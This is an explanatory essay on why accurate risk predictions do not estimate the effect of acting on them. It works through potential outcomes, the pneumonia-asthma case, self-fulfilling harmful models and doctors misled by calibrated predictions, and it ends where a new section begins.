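# Predicting Outcomes versus Estimating the Effect of Acting on a Recommendation

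## How does predicting an outcome differ from predicting the effect of an action?

Lenders, hospitals, colleges and courts use statistical models to help make decisions about individuals. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples: a forecast of default informs a loan decision, a forecast of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) brings a patient early attention, and a forecast of dropping out directs advising hours to a student. In each case the model predicts what will happen to the person, but the decision-maker also needs to know how much the loan, early attention or advising would change that outcome.

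An accurate forecast of which students will file for financial aid on time doesn't measure how much a reminder would raise each student's chances. American college students have to renew their application for federal aid every year, and many do it late. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment in which the City University of New York sent extra texts and emails to a random share of its students. Suppose a college can remind only one of two students, Ana and Ben. A reminder would raise Ana's chance of filing on time from 10% to 12%, and Ben's from 50% to 65%. If the college reminds the student less likely to file without a reminder, it will choose Ana and gain two percentage points instead of fifteen.

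### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express the difference using potential outcomes notation. Let X be a person's recorded features, let T be 1 if the person received the action and 0 if not, and let Y be the outcome recorded later. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the action and Y(0) without it. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), where "treatment" means any action, from a drug to a text message.

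A risk model estimates

E[Y | X = x],

the average recorded outcome among people with features x. When the outcome is a yes or a no, this is simply its probability. An uplift model, which ranks people by how much an action would change their outcome, needs a different quantity:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference the action makes among people with features x. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* classifies risk predictions as descriptive and effect predictions as causal.

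The recorded outcomes arose under some historical policy, the rule or habit that determined who received the action in the past. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a person with features x received it. In the 2017 round of the New York experiment, the researchers set e(x) to one half for everyone. In a hospital, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and vary between kinds of patients.

A college or hospital that adopts a new rule π for assigning the action wants to know the rule's policy value, E[Y(π(X))], which is the average outcome if the rule governed everyone's treatment. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that when Y is a benefit and the budget covers only part of the population, the highest-value rule treats the people with the largest CATE.

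### Why nobody observes an individual effect

The main obstacle is that nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that no data can fully test. The first assumes that nothing would have changed without the action. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That conclusion would be less certain if the light had been flickering all evening, and people seldom stay constant enough for this approach. The second estimates the average effect across people instead of the effect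 on each individual. Outcomes among people who received the action give information about the average of Y(1), and outcomes among those who did not receive it give information about the average of Y(0). The difference between the two averages is the average effect.

Even a perfectly run trial cannot show how a treatment affects each individual, however many patients it enrolls. Suppose such a trial finds that a drug cuts deaths from 15% to 5%. The drug may have saved ten people in every hundred and harmed nobody, or it may have saved fifteen and killed five who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities produce the same two death rates, and the trial cannot distinguish between them because each patient receives either the drug or nothing. So even a perfectly accurate CATE is an average over people with the same recorded characteristics, and any one of them may respond differently.

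### What an observed rate mixes together

A risk model usually learns from a population in which some people received the action and others did not. Divide the people with features x into those two groups, and their average outcome is a weighted average:

E[Y | X = x] = e(x) · E[Y | T = 1, X = x] + (1 − e(x)) · E[Y | T = 0, X = x].

So far this is arithmetic, true of any data. Reading it as a statement about potential outcomes takes two further steps. The recorded outcome of a treated person has to be that person's Y(1), and the recorded outcome of an untreated person has to be Y(0). And among people with features x, who received the action has to be unrelated to how they would have fared, an assumption called exchangeability. The treated can then stand in for everyone with those features, and so can the untreated. Writing μ₁(x) for the average of Y(1) and μ₀(x) for the average of Y(0) among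 people with features x gives the mixture identity:

E[Y | X = x] = e(x) · μ₁(x) + (1 − e(x)) · μ₀(x).

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, write it for any policy: the expected outcome is an average over whatever treatments that policy hands out. Rearranging the terms makes the difficulty plainer. With τ(x) for the CATE,

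E[Y | X = x] = μ₀(x) + e(x) · τ(x).

The observed risk for people with characteristics x is their untreated risk plus the treatment effect multiplied by e(x), the share of such people treated in past practice. A risk model estimates only the observed risk. Even if e(x) is also known, that is not enough to determine both the untreated risk and the effect.

If half of a group of patients received a treatment and 10% of the whole group died, a perfect risk model would give each patient a 10% risk of death. The table shows three treatments that would each have produced that figure.

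| Treatment | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated | Observed rate, half treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5% | 15% | 10% | −10 points |
| Useless | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Harmful | 15% | 5% | 10% | +10 points |

If the treatment is helpful, the policy value is 5% deaths for treating everyone and 15% for treating no one, and these values are reversed if it is harmful. Larger effects are also possible because, with half the group treated, the two death rates only have to add up to 20%. The prediction is therefore equally consistent with any effect from a 20-point fall in the death rate to a 20-point rise.

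More data of the same kind would not help. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove that if two states of the world generate the same distribution of data but differ in the quantity of interest, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both. In the example, a method that worked in both worlds would have to give estimates close to −10 and close to +10, each with probability approaching one, on the same data, which is impossible.

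Records that include T do help. In the 2017 New York data, 37% of students filed on time without the reminders and 43% with them. Pooling the two halves and dropping T, the column that shows who got a reminder, leaves only an overall filing rate of about 40%, which matches neither group's rate.

Past practice can also lie at one end of the scale. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, imagine a doctor whose model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who received minimal treatment, e(x) was near 0, the prediction estimates μ₀, and heavy treatment may extend the patient's life. If it learned from patients who received the heaviest treatment available, the prediction estimates μ₁, and palliative care is probably kinder. The forecast is the same, and it supports opposite decisions. (In a well-known study of pneumonia, patients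 with asthma looked low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.)

Many users of risk models want the untreated risk, μ₀(x), which is the risk without treatment. The rearranged identity shows that where treatment helps, the observed risk is lower than the untreated risk by e(x) times the size of the effect. In the helpful row of the table, the observed risk is 10% and the untreated risk is 15%. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of QRISK3, a calculator of a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers began with people who were not taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) but ignored whether they started taking them later. QRISK3's estimates therefore describe a population in which some people went on to take statins, and a doctor who reads them as untreated risks may prescribe too little.

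Language models make the same mistake when they write the analysis. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic for prediction code in child welfare, health care and job training, where the useful target was the expected outcome without intervention. Given only a general description of the setting and the data, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code suited to that target in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. The figure was 78% in job training, perhaps because that dataset is standard in the causal inference literature. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation included the fact that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code still trained on those outcomes. When the prompt described in ordinary language how the intervention affects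 outcomes and when people would use the predictions, 448 of 450 responses from these newer models used the right target.

### Three assumptions that connect records to effects

Records that include T give the difference between treated and untreated people with the same features, E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]. That difference equals the CATE if three assumptions hold. Labrecque (2026) explains them in *How do causal assumptions work?* with an invented prenatal programme, in which 2.3 newborns die per 1,000 births at hospitals that use the programme, compared with 2.6 at hospitals that do not.

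Consistency means that the recorded outcome of someone who received the action is the Y(1) we have in mind, and the recorded outcome of someone who did not is the Y(0) we have in mind. It can fail because some hospitals that report using the programme may have left out parts of it, and "no programme" may cover several kinds of usual care. If so, the figure of 2.3 applies to a somewhat different treatment from the one under discussion.

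Exchangeability has already appeared in the mixture identity. It breaks down if, say, large specialist hospitals have better results anyway and are also quicker to adopt the programme, because part of the gap then reflects the hospitals themselves. This is confounding. Comparing specialist hospitals only with one another removes it, provided no other such difference remains. Holland's algebra shows what is at stake: if the action has the same effect on everybody, the observed gap equals that effect plus

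E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0],

the difference between how the two groups would have fared untreated. Nobody can compute this term from the records, since it involves the untreated outcomes of treated people. An analyst has to argue that it is zero among people with the same features, which is hard to do when doctors chose treatments for reasons they never wrote down.

Positivity, also called overlap, requires e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of features that matters. Always treating certain cases violates it, and so does never treating them. If no ordinary hospital ever used the programme, there are no treated ordinary hospitals to compare with the untreated ones, but a regression still returns an estimate. In one version of Labrecque's example, a regression that adjusts for hospital type gives an effect of zero, and that estimate comes entirely from the specialist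 hospitals. Unlike exchangeability, positivity can be checked by counting treated and untreated cases of each kind.

Labrecque adds accurate measurement as a fourth requirement. If ten of the fifty hospitals in each group are misrecorded, the apparent benefit shrinks from 0.3 deaths per 1,000 births to 0.18.

Randomisation ensures exchangeability and positivity. When a coin toss decides T, the decision cannot depend on how anyone would have fared, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, though small trials can still be unbalanced by chance. The toss also gives every kind of person a known chance of being in either group. Consistency still depends on delivering the action as described. Because the reminders were assigned at random, Athey and colleagues can attribute the 2017 rise in filing (6.4 percentage points before rounding) to them. The same gap between students who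 had asked for reminders and students who had not would have been much weaker evidence that reminders work.

### Discrimination and calibration

Developers of risk models mostly report two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines discrimination as how far a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the event above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the people to whom a model assigns a 10% risk should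 have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in a validation study. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but make the model badly calibrated, because every woman's predicted risk would be 1% or less.

Both measures compare predictions with the recorded Y, so they assess only the estimate of E[Y | X = x]. In the 10% example, the risk model is perfectly calibrated whether the treatment saves patients or kills them, and its AUC across a wider population can also be the same in both cases. Nyberg and colleagues construct two worlds with the same distribution of features and outcomes, and hence the same perfectly calibrated predictor. One unit of treatment raises the average outcome by one in the first world and lowers it by one in the second.

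Van Calster and colleagues warn against citing good discrimination and calibration as proof that a model can guide decisions. They also ask for a measure of clinical utility, which weighs false positives and false negatives by their consequences. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when ADNEX puts the probability of malignancy at 10% or more. This threshold implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of operating needlessly. That ratio accounts for the effect of surgery, and it comes from clinical judgement and doesn't depend on how accurate ADNEX is.

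Even predictions of untreated risk need their own performance measures, because the recorded outcomes of treated patients do not show how they would have fared without treatment. *Prediction Under Interventions* develops such measures for risks under a specified course of treatment and applies them to the allocation of donor livers. But according to the review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, most available models in that field still estimate prognosis under whatever care patients received, and doctors should not treat them as validated tools for choosing a therapy.

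## What happened in the pneumonia and asthma case?

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in the Cost-Effective Health-Care project tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. The clinical researchers were at the University of Pittsburgh, and the machine-learning researchers were there and at Carnegie Mellon University. Hospital care cost at least eighteen times as much as home care, and people with mild pneumonia were usually more comfortable at home. The researchers planned to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

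*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes an early attempt, which used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s. A program learned if-then rules from 9,847 of these records. One rule labelled patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen pressure was above a certain level. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. When the researchers weighted a missed death thirty times as heavily as a needless "high risk" label, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

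But all 1,521 patients had been admitted to hospital, so the records could not show how any of them would have fared at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated the assumption the project needed: a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. If Y is death and T is admission, a low average Y(1) has to imply a low average Y(0). They thought it would be unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model instead.

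The assumption is weakest for patients who do well because of hospital care, and pneumonia patients with asthma are a likely example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program found a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than among other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data.

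### Why the neural networks stayed out of the trial

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 hospital patients.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported the larger gap. It used a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some treated at home and some in hospital, to predict "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some intensive-care admissions. The best network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression had 0.774. But logistic regression had reached 0.829 with half as many training patients, and the rule learner reached 0.851. Much of the gap therefore comes from logistic regression getting worse with more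 data, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables.

The team still decided against using the networks in a planned clinical trial. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, whose risk might look low because doctors treat them aggressively. The team instead used readable models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

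Even with a readable model, the researchers did not know how hospital patients would have fared at home. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues calculated that doctors following their best network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, instead of the 280 they did send home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments. However, 132 of the 394 had received hospital treatment, and the calculation assumes that they would have had the same outcomes at home.

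Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption and called their results preliminary. They also cited a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced hospital use without harming patients. That trial is better evidence than any AUC about whether to act on predictions, although it tested a different model.

### The pattern in the 2015 re-analysis

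Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 hospital patients with newer methods. The data had 46 features for each patient, and 10.86% of the patients had died. Their main tool was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that a doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. A version called GA2M also includes some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

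Here β₀ sets the baseline risk, each fⱼ is the graph for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.854 and GA2M with ten pairs had 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees.

The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph showed lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Presumably doctors don't order the test for people who look well, in which case a missing result reflects the doctor's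 judgement.

### Intensive care, early arrival or milder illness?

In the records, hospitalised pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than those without it. The reason is less certain. The 2015 paper attributes the lower risk to treatment, because asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care and the care worked. In Caruana's more tentative 2017 account, the doctors think that asthmatics probably sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing, and that they were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care. The North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana mentions early care-seeking first and high-quality care second. None of these accounts gives the share of asthmatics who went to intensive care or how long they took to arrive.

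If intensive care kept asthmatics alive, sending them home would take away the care that made their predicted risk low. Early arrival happens before the doctor decides on treatment, so sending a patient home wouldn't undo it. An asthmatic who comes in on the first day of symptoms might do well at home on antibiotics, and the low prediction would then be closer to the risk without hospital care.

Doctors may also admit asthmatics with pneumonia that they would consider too mild to admit other patients. Hospitalised asthmatics would then die less often than other inpatients even if hospital care did nothing for them.

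Some evidence from influenza counts against this last explanation. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* discusses a clinical report by Myles and colleagues, in which hospitalised asthmatics had better outcomes than other patients, even though they had pneumonia as often on admission and were more likely to have severe breathing problems. Myles and colleagues thought that steroids taken before admission had contributed, which would be another advantage the asthmatics had before the doctor's decision.

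Research on severe sepsis also suggests that access to intensive care may not fully explain the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, where all the patients were in intensive care, 21.6% of 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of 2,327 patients without asthma. These are raw rates, however, and the patients with asthma may have been younger or less ill when they entered intensive care.

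The advantage does not always appear in ordinary pneumonia. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 patients and found that the 139 asthmatics had similar outcomes to the rest, despite being nine years younger on average. With so few asthmatics, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

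*Severity and outcomes of hospitalised community-acquired pneumonia in COPD patients* (2012) reports that pneumonia patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease arrived at hospital in worse condition than those without it but died no more often. Antibiotics taken before admission may have helped them.

None of this evidence comes from the hospitals in the original data. The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it is an informed guess by the project's doctors. The claim that asthmatics would have done much worse at home also rests on medical knowledge, because the 14,199 records include no patients treated at home.

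### An invented ward

An example with invented numbers shows what follows if the intensive-care explanation is right. Suppose a hospital treats some patients intensively and sends the rest home.

| Patients | Treated intensively | Deaths if treated | Deaths if sent home | Observed deaths | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 95% | 8% | 25% | 8.9% | −17 points |
| Without asthma | 20% | 7% | 12% | 11.0% | −5 points |

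By the mixture identity, the observed death rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 25% = 8.85% for asthmatics and 0.20 × 7% + 0.80 × 12% = 11.0% for the others. A perfectly calibrated risk model would therefore rank asthmatics as the safer group. If the hospital sent all asthmatics home because of that ranking, it would be sending home the group that benefits more from staying, and deaths per 1,000 asthmatics would rise from about 89 to 250, an increase of about 161.

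Suppose that 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without it arrive, and the hospital can treat only 1,000 people intensively. If it treats the group with the higher observed risk, which is the patients without asthma, 70 of them die, along with 250 asthmatics at home, for a total of 320 deaths. If it treats the asthmatics instead, 80 of them die, along with 120 of the other patients, for a total of 200.

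The right choice depends on the asthmatics' death rate if they are sent home, which the risk model doesn't estimate. If early arrival explained their good results, that rate might be 9% instead of 25%. Their observed death rate would hardly change, falling from 8.9% to about 8%. But treatment would save only one in every hundred asthmatics, compared with five in every hundred other patients, so the hospital would do better to treat the others. Total deaths would be 160 if it treated the others and 200 if it treated the asthmatics.

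### Why the repairs do not estimate the benefit of admission

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a model that has learned the asthma pattern. Suppose the invented ward has 1,000 patients of each kind and the original home death rate of 25%. A useful repair would recover the untreated risk of 25% or, better, the 17-point benefit of treatment. The repairs give the following predictions for asthmatics.

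| Repair | Predicted death rate for asthmatics |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Drop the asthma feature | 9.9% |
| Drop the asthmatic patients | 11.0% |
| Relabel every asthmatic as having died | 100% |
| Set the asthma weight to zero | 11.0% |
| Raise the asthma weight by hand | Whatever the editor chooses |

Without the asthma feature, the model predicts the ward's overall death rate for everyone. It no longer ranks asthmatics as safer, but it also cannot prioritize the people who need treatment most. In real data, the model could still learn the pattern from related features. The pneumonia records, for instance, include wheezing and a count of how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, each patient has. Caruana also warned in 2017 that removing such variables does not solve the problem.

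Dropping the patients with asthma produces a model of people without asthma. The 11.0% that the model predicts is their death rate when one in five of them receives intensive treatment. Applying that figure to asthmatics assumes they would respond like everyone else, which the doctors doubted.

Relabelling leads to the right decision in this ward, because the hospital would admit every asthmatic. But the relabelled records would look the same if intensive treatment did nothing for asthmatics, or killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues point out that relabelling confounds receiving care with dying.

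Editing the asthma weight by hand is the most attractive repair because it lets doctors use what they know, but they would need to know already how often asthmatics die at home. A logistic regression fitted to the ward would give asthma a weight of −0.24 on the log-odds scale. Setting the weight to zero would give asthmatics the same prediction as everyone else. To match the untreated risk of 25%, doctors would have to set it to +0.99, a number they couldn't get from the risk model.

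Even then, the model would predict asthmatics' risk without treatment, but everyone else's average risk across treated and untreated patients. The benefit of admission also depends on how often asthmatics die with treatment, which the edit leaves out. Doctors may still be right to make the edit, because a rough correction based on clinical knowledge can be much safer than none. But the edit is a judgement about the effect of treatment, and its accuracy depends on the doctors who make it.

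Estimating the benefit would require comparing the outcomes of similar patients at home and in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar approach, using the second dataset to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment. The best network of 2005 was trained to predict the place of treatment as an extra result, alongside length of stay and cost, but it did not give a doctor separate predictions for home and hospital.

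### What readable models can and cannot reveal

Readable models made it possible to find the patterns in this case. The rule learner showed the asthma pattern in a form that any doctor could question, and the additive model later showed the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. A high AUC would not have revealed any of them, because all three patterns make predictions of the recorded deaths more accurate. In the 2024 interview, Caruana says that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. A hospital has little chance of checking this sweeping claim if it cannot inspect its model.

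Caruana and colleagues warn against treating the graphs as causal, since adding or removing one feature can change the graphs for others. They could not say whether predicted pneumonia risk jumps at about age 86 because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or because of an artefact of the model. In a newer study of 431,092 Spanish patients, *Cardiovascular Comorbidities as Key Drivers of In-Hospital Mortality in Pneumonia*, Garcia-Carretero, Valle Borrego and colleagues noted that nobody had examined whether the importance that models assign to heart conditions reflects causal effects.

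Doctors are also most likely to notice a pattern when it contradicts what they expect. Suppose the invented ward had treated 60% of its asthmatics intensively instead of 95%. Their observed death rate would be 14.8%, higher than the 11.0% for other patients, and the model would show asthma raising the risk, as doctors would expect. The prediction would still be ten percentage points below the asthmatics' untreated risk, but doctors would have no obvious reason to correct it.

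## How can an accurate model do harm once people act on it?

In the pneumonia project, doctors questioned the asthma pattern before anyone used it to send patients home. If a hospital had already acted on such a model, a later check of its accuracy might not have exposed the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can lead doctors to withhold an effective treatment, and that the model's AUC can rise as a result.

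### Withholding radiotherapy from the wrong patients

In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, so the centre now treats only the people who don't benefit.

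To see what happens to the AUC, suppose the centre has 500 patients with each kind of tumour and treats only those whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Survival before the model | Survival after the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The model learned from patients who all received radiotherapy, so it predicts 70% and 50% survival, and both predictions are correct for those patients. Once the centre applies its rule, the number of survivors falls from 600 to 500.

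Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before the change, 350 of the 600 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 250 of the 400 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, the figures were 350 of 500 survivors and 350 of 500 deaths, and the AUC was 0.70. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the extra hundred deaths all occur among patients with the lower prediction.

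Doctors use predictions this way. The Manchester score, for example, predicts survival in small cell lung cancer so that doctors can avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

### When does harm raise the AUC?

The general result concerns a single binary feature X, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Under the historical policy π₀, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy π_f, they treat a patient only if the model's prediction f(x) is above a threshold λ. The new policy treats only one of the two groups, so treatment changes for exactly one group. The mix of patients stays the same.

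van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment:

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀).

A model is *harmful* here if acting on it makes the expected outcome in some group worse than it was under the historical policy. In this set-up, harm to one group also worsens the average outcome, because nothing changes for the other group.

The outcome Y = 1 can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. The model is self-fulfilling if treatment does not lower the probability of Y = 1 in either group, and it is not self-fulfilling if treatment lowers that probability in both. The new rule does harm when it removes a treatment that helped a group or adds one that hurts it.

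Together, these results cover a common situation in which a hospital has given everyone a treatment that improves survival in both groups, and now withholds it from patients with a poor predicted prognosis. The model is then always both harmful and self-fulfilling, however well it performed on historical data, because its earlier AUC does not appear in the condition for either harm or self-fulfillment.

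The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens. Because only one group's treatment has changed, anyone who knows the historical policy can work out whether that group is now better or worse off:

| Whom the new rule treats | Historical policy | Who is affected | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Poor-prognosis patients lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
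| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Good-prognosis patients gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. Survival did not change for patients with slow-growing tumours, so the AUC could rise only if patients with fast-growing tumours did worse.

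van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large these changes could be. They varied the share of patients with the feature (20% or 50%), the strength of its association with the outcome, the effect of treatment and the difference in that effect between the groups. The odds ratios they used went no higher than 2.5. Even among treatments that helped on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared when the treatment effect differed little between the groups. The simulations show that moderate effects are enough to produce the problem, but they cannot show how often it happens in hospitals.

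### What if the model stays well calibrated?

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed the problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, acting on it has not changed the outcomes it predicts.

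The proof follows from the mixture identity. Let r₀(x) be the average outcome for patients with feature x under the historical policy, and r_f(x) the average under the new one. As before, μ₀(x) is the average untreated outcome and τ(x) is the CATE:

r₀(x) = μ₀(x) + π₀(x) · τ(x)

r_f(x) = μ₀(x) + π_f(x) · τ(x)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

r_f(x) − r₀(x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) · τ(x).

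The new rule treats the two groups differently, so the model must give them different predictions. Calibration on the historical data then means that f(x) = r₀(x) for each group, and calibration after deployment means that f(x) = r_f(x). If both hold, r₀(x) = r_f(x) and the left-hand side is zero. So for each group, either the policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect.

If the same model is calibrated both before and after people act on it, and the mix of patients stays the same, the average outcome can't change, even with many features and a more complicated policy. This is because a calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome, and the average prediction is the same both times. Some patients could still do better and others worse, with the gains and losses canceling out among patients who share a prediction.

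van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That is too strong if the treatment has costs that Y leaves out. Suppose the medical centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for their survival. The pneumonia researchers likewise hoped to cut hospital stays without increasing deaths.

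### How a perfectly calibrated prediction can mislead a rational doctor

In the examples so far, doctors have followed a fixed rule. In practice, a doctor may combine a prediction with other knowledge, and Nyberg and colleagues show that this can also go wrong. They model a perfectly rational decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

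In their example, the average outcome for a patient with feature x who receives dose a is

x + b · a,

where b is the effect of one unit of treatment and higher outcomes are better. The true effect is b = 1, and past patients received an average dose of 1. A model that ignores treatment therefore predicts x + 1, and this prediction is perfectly calibrated.

A doctor sees a patient with x = 1 and must choose between a dose of 1 and a dose of 0. The doctor's best but uncertain guess is that b is 1, and the doctor will treat if the expected benefit is more than 0.5. Without the model, the doctor would treat the patient, and the expected outcome would be 2.

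The model predicts 2. But the doctor is certain, wrongly, that past patients received an average dose of −1. (A negative dose makes sense if zero stands for some standard amount.) The doctor therefore reasons that

2 = 1 + b · (−1),

which gives b = −1. The treatment now seems harmful, so the doctor withholds it, and the patient's expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. If the model's documentation had stated the true average dose, the equation would have been 2 = 1 + b · 1. The doctor would then have concluded that b = 1 and treated the patient.

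The same mistake can occur when patients either receive a treatment or don't, and the doctor misjudges how many past patients received it. Suppose a doctor knows that 40% of patients survive without treatment, and a model predicts 50% survival. If a quarter of past patients received the treatment, it must have raised their survival by 40 percentage points, because a quarter of 40 is the 10-point difference. A doctor who believes that everyone received it will estimate the effect at only 10 points. If the side effects are worth bearing only for a gain of more than 20 points, this doctor will withhold a treatment that would double the patient's chance of survival. Telling the doctor that 25% of past patients were treated would correct the decision.

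This repair works only because the doctor already knows the untreated survival rate. Without it, the treatment rate alone would not reveal the effect.

Nyberg and colleagues also simulated a doctor choosing between two doses of chemotherapy with the help of a model trained on 1,000 patients. The prediction improved outcomes when the doctor was wrong only about the treatment's effect, because it corrected that mistake, but it could make outcomes worse than they would have been without it when the doctor was wrong about past doses. The simulations used artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and real doctors do not update their beliefs as precisely as the simulated one did.

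For models used in practice, Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking future users what they believe about past treatment and its effects, simulating their decisions with and without the model, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. They would still need to test whether this audit predicts how people behave.

### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

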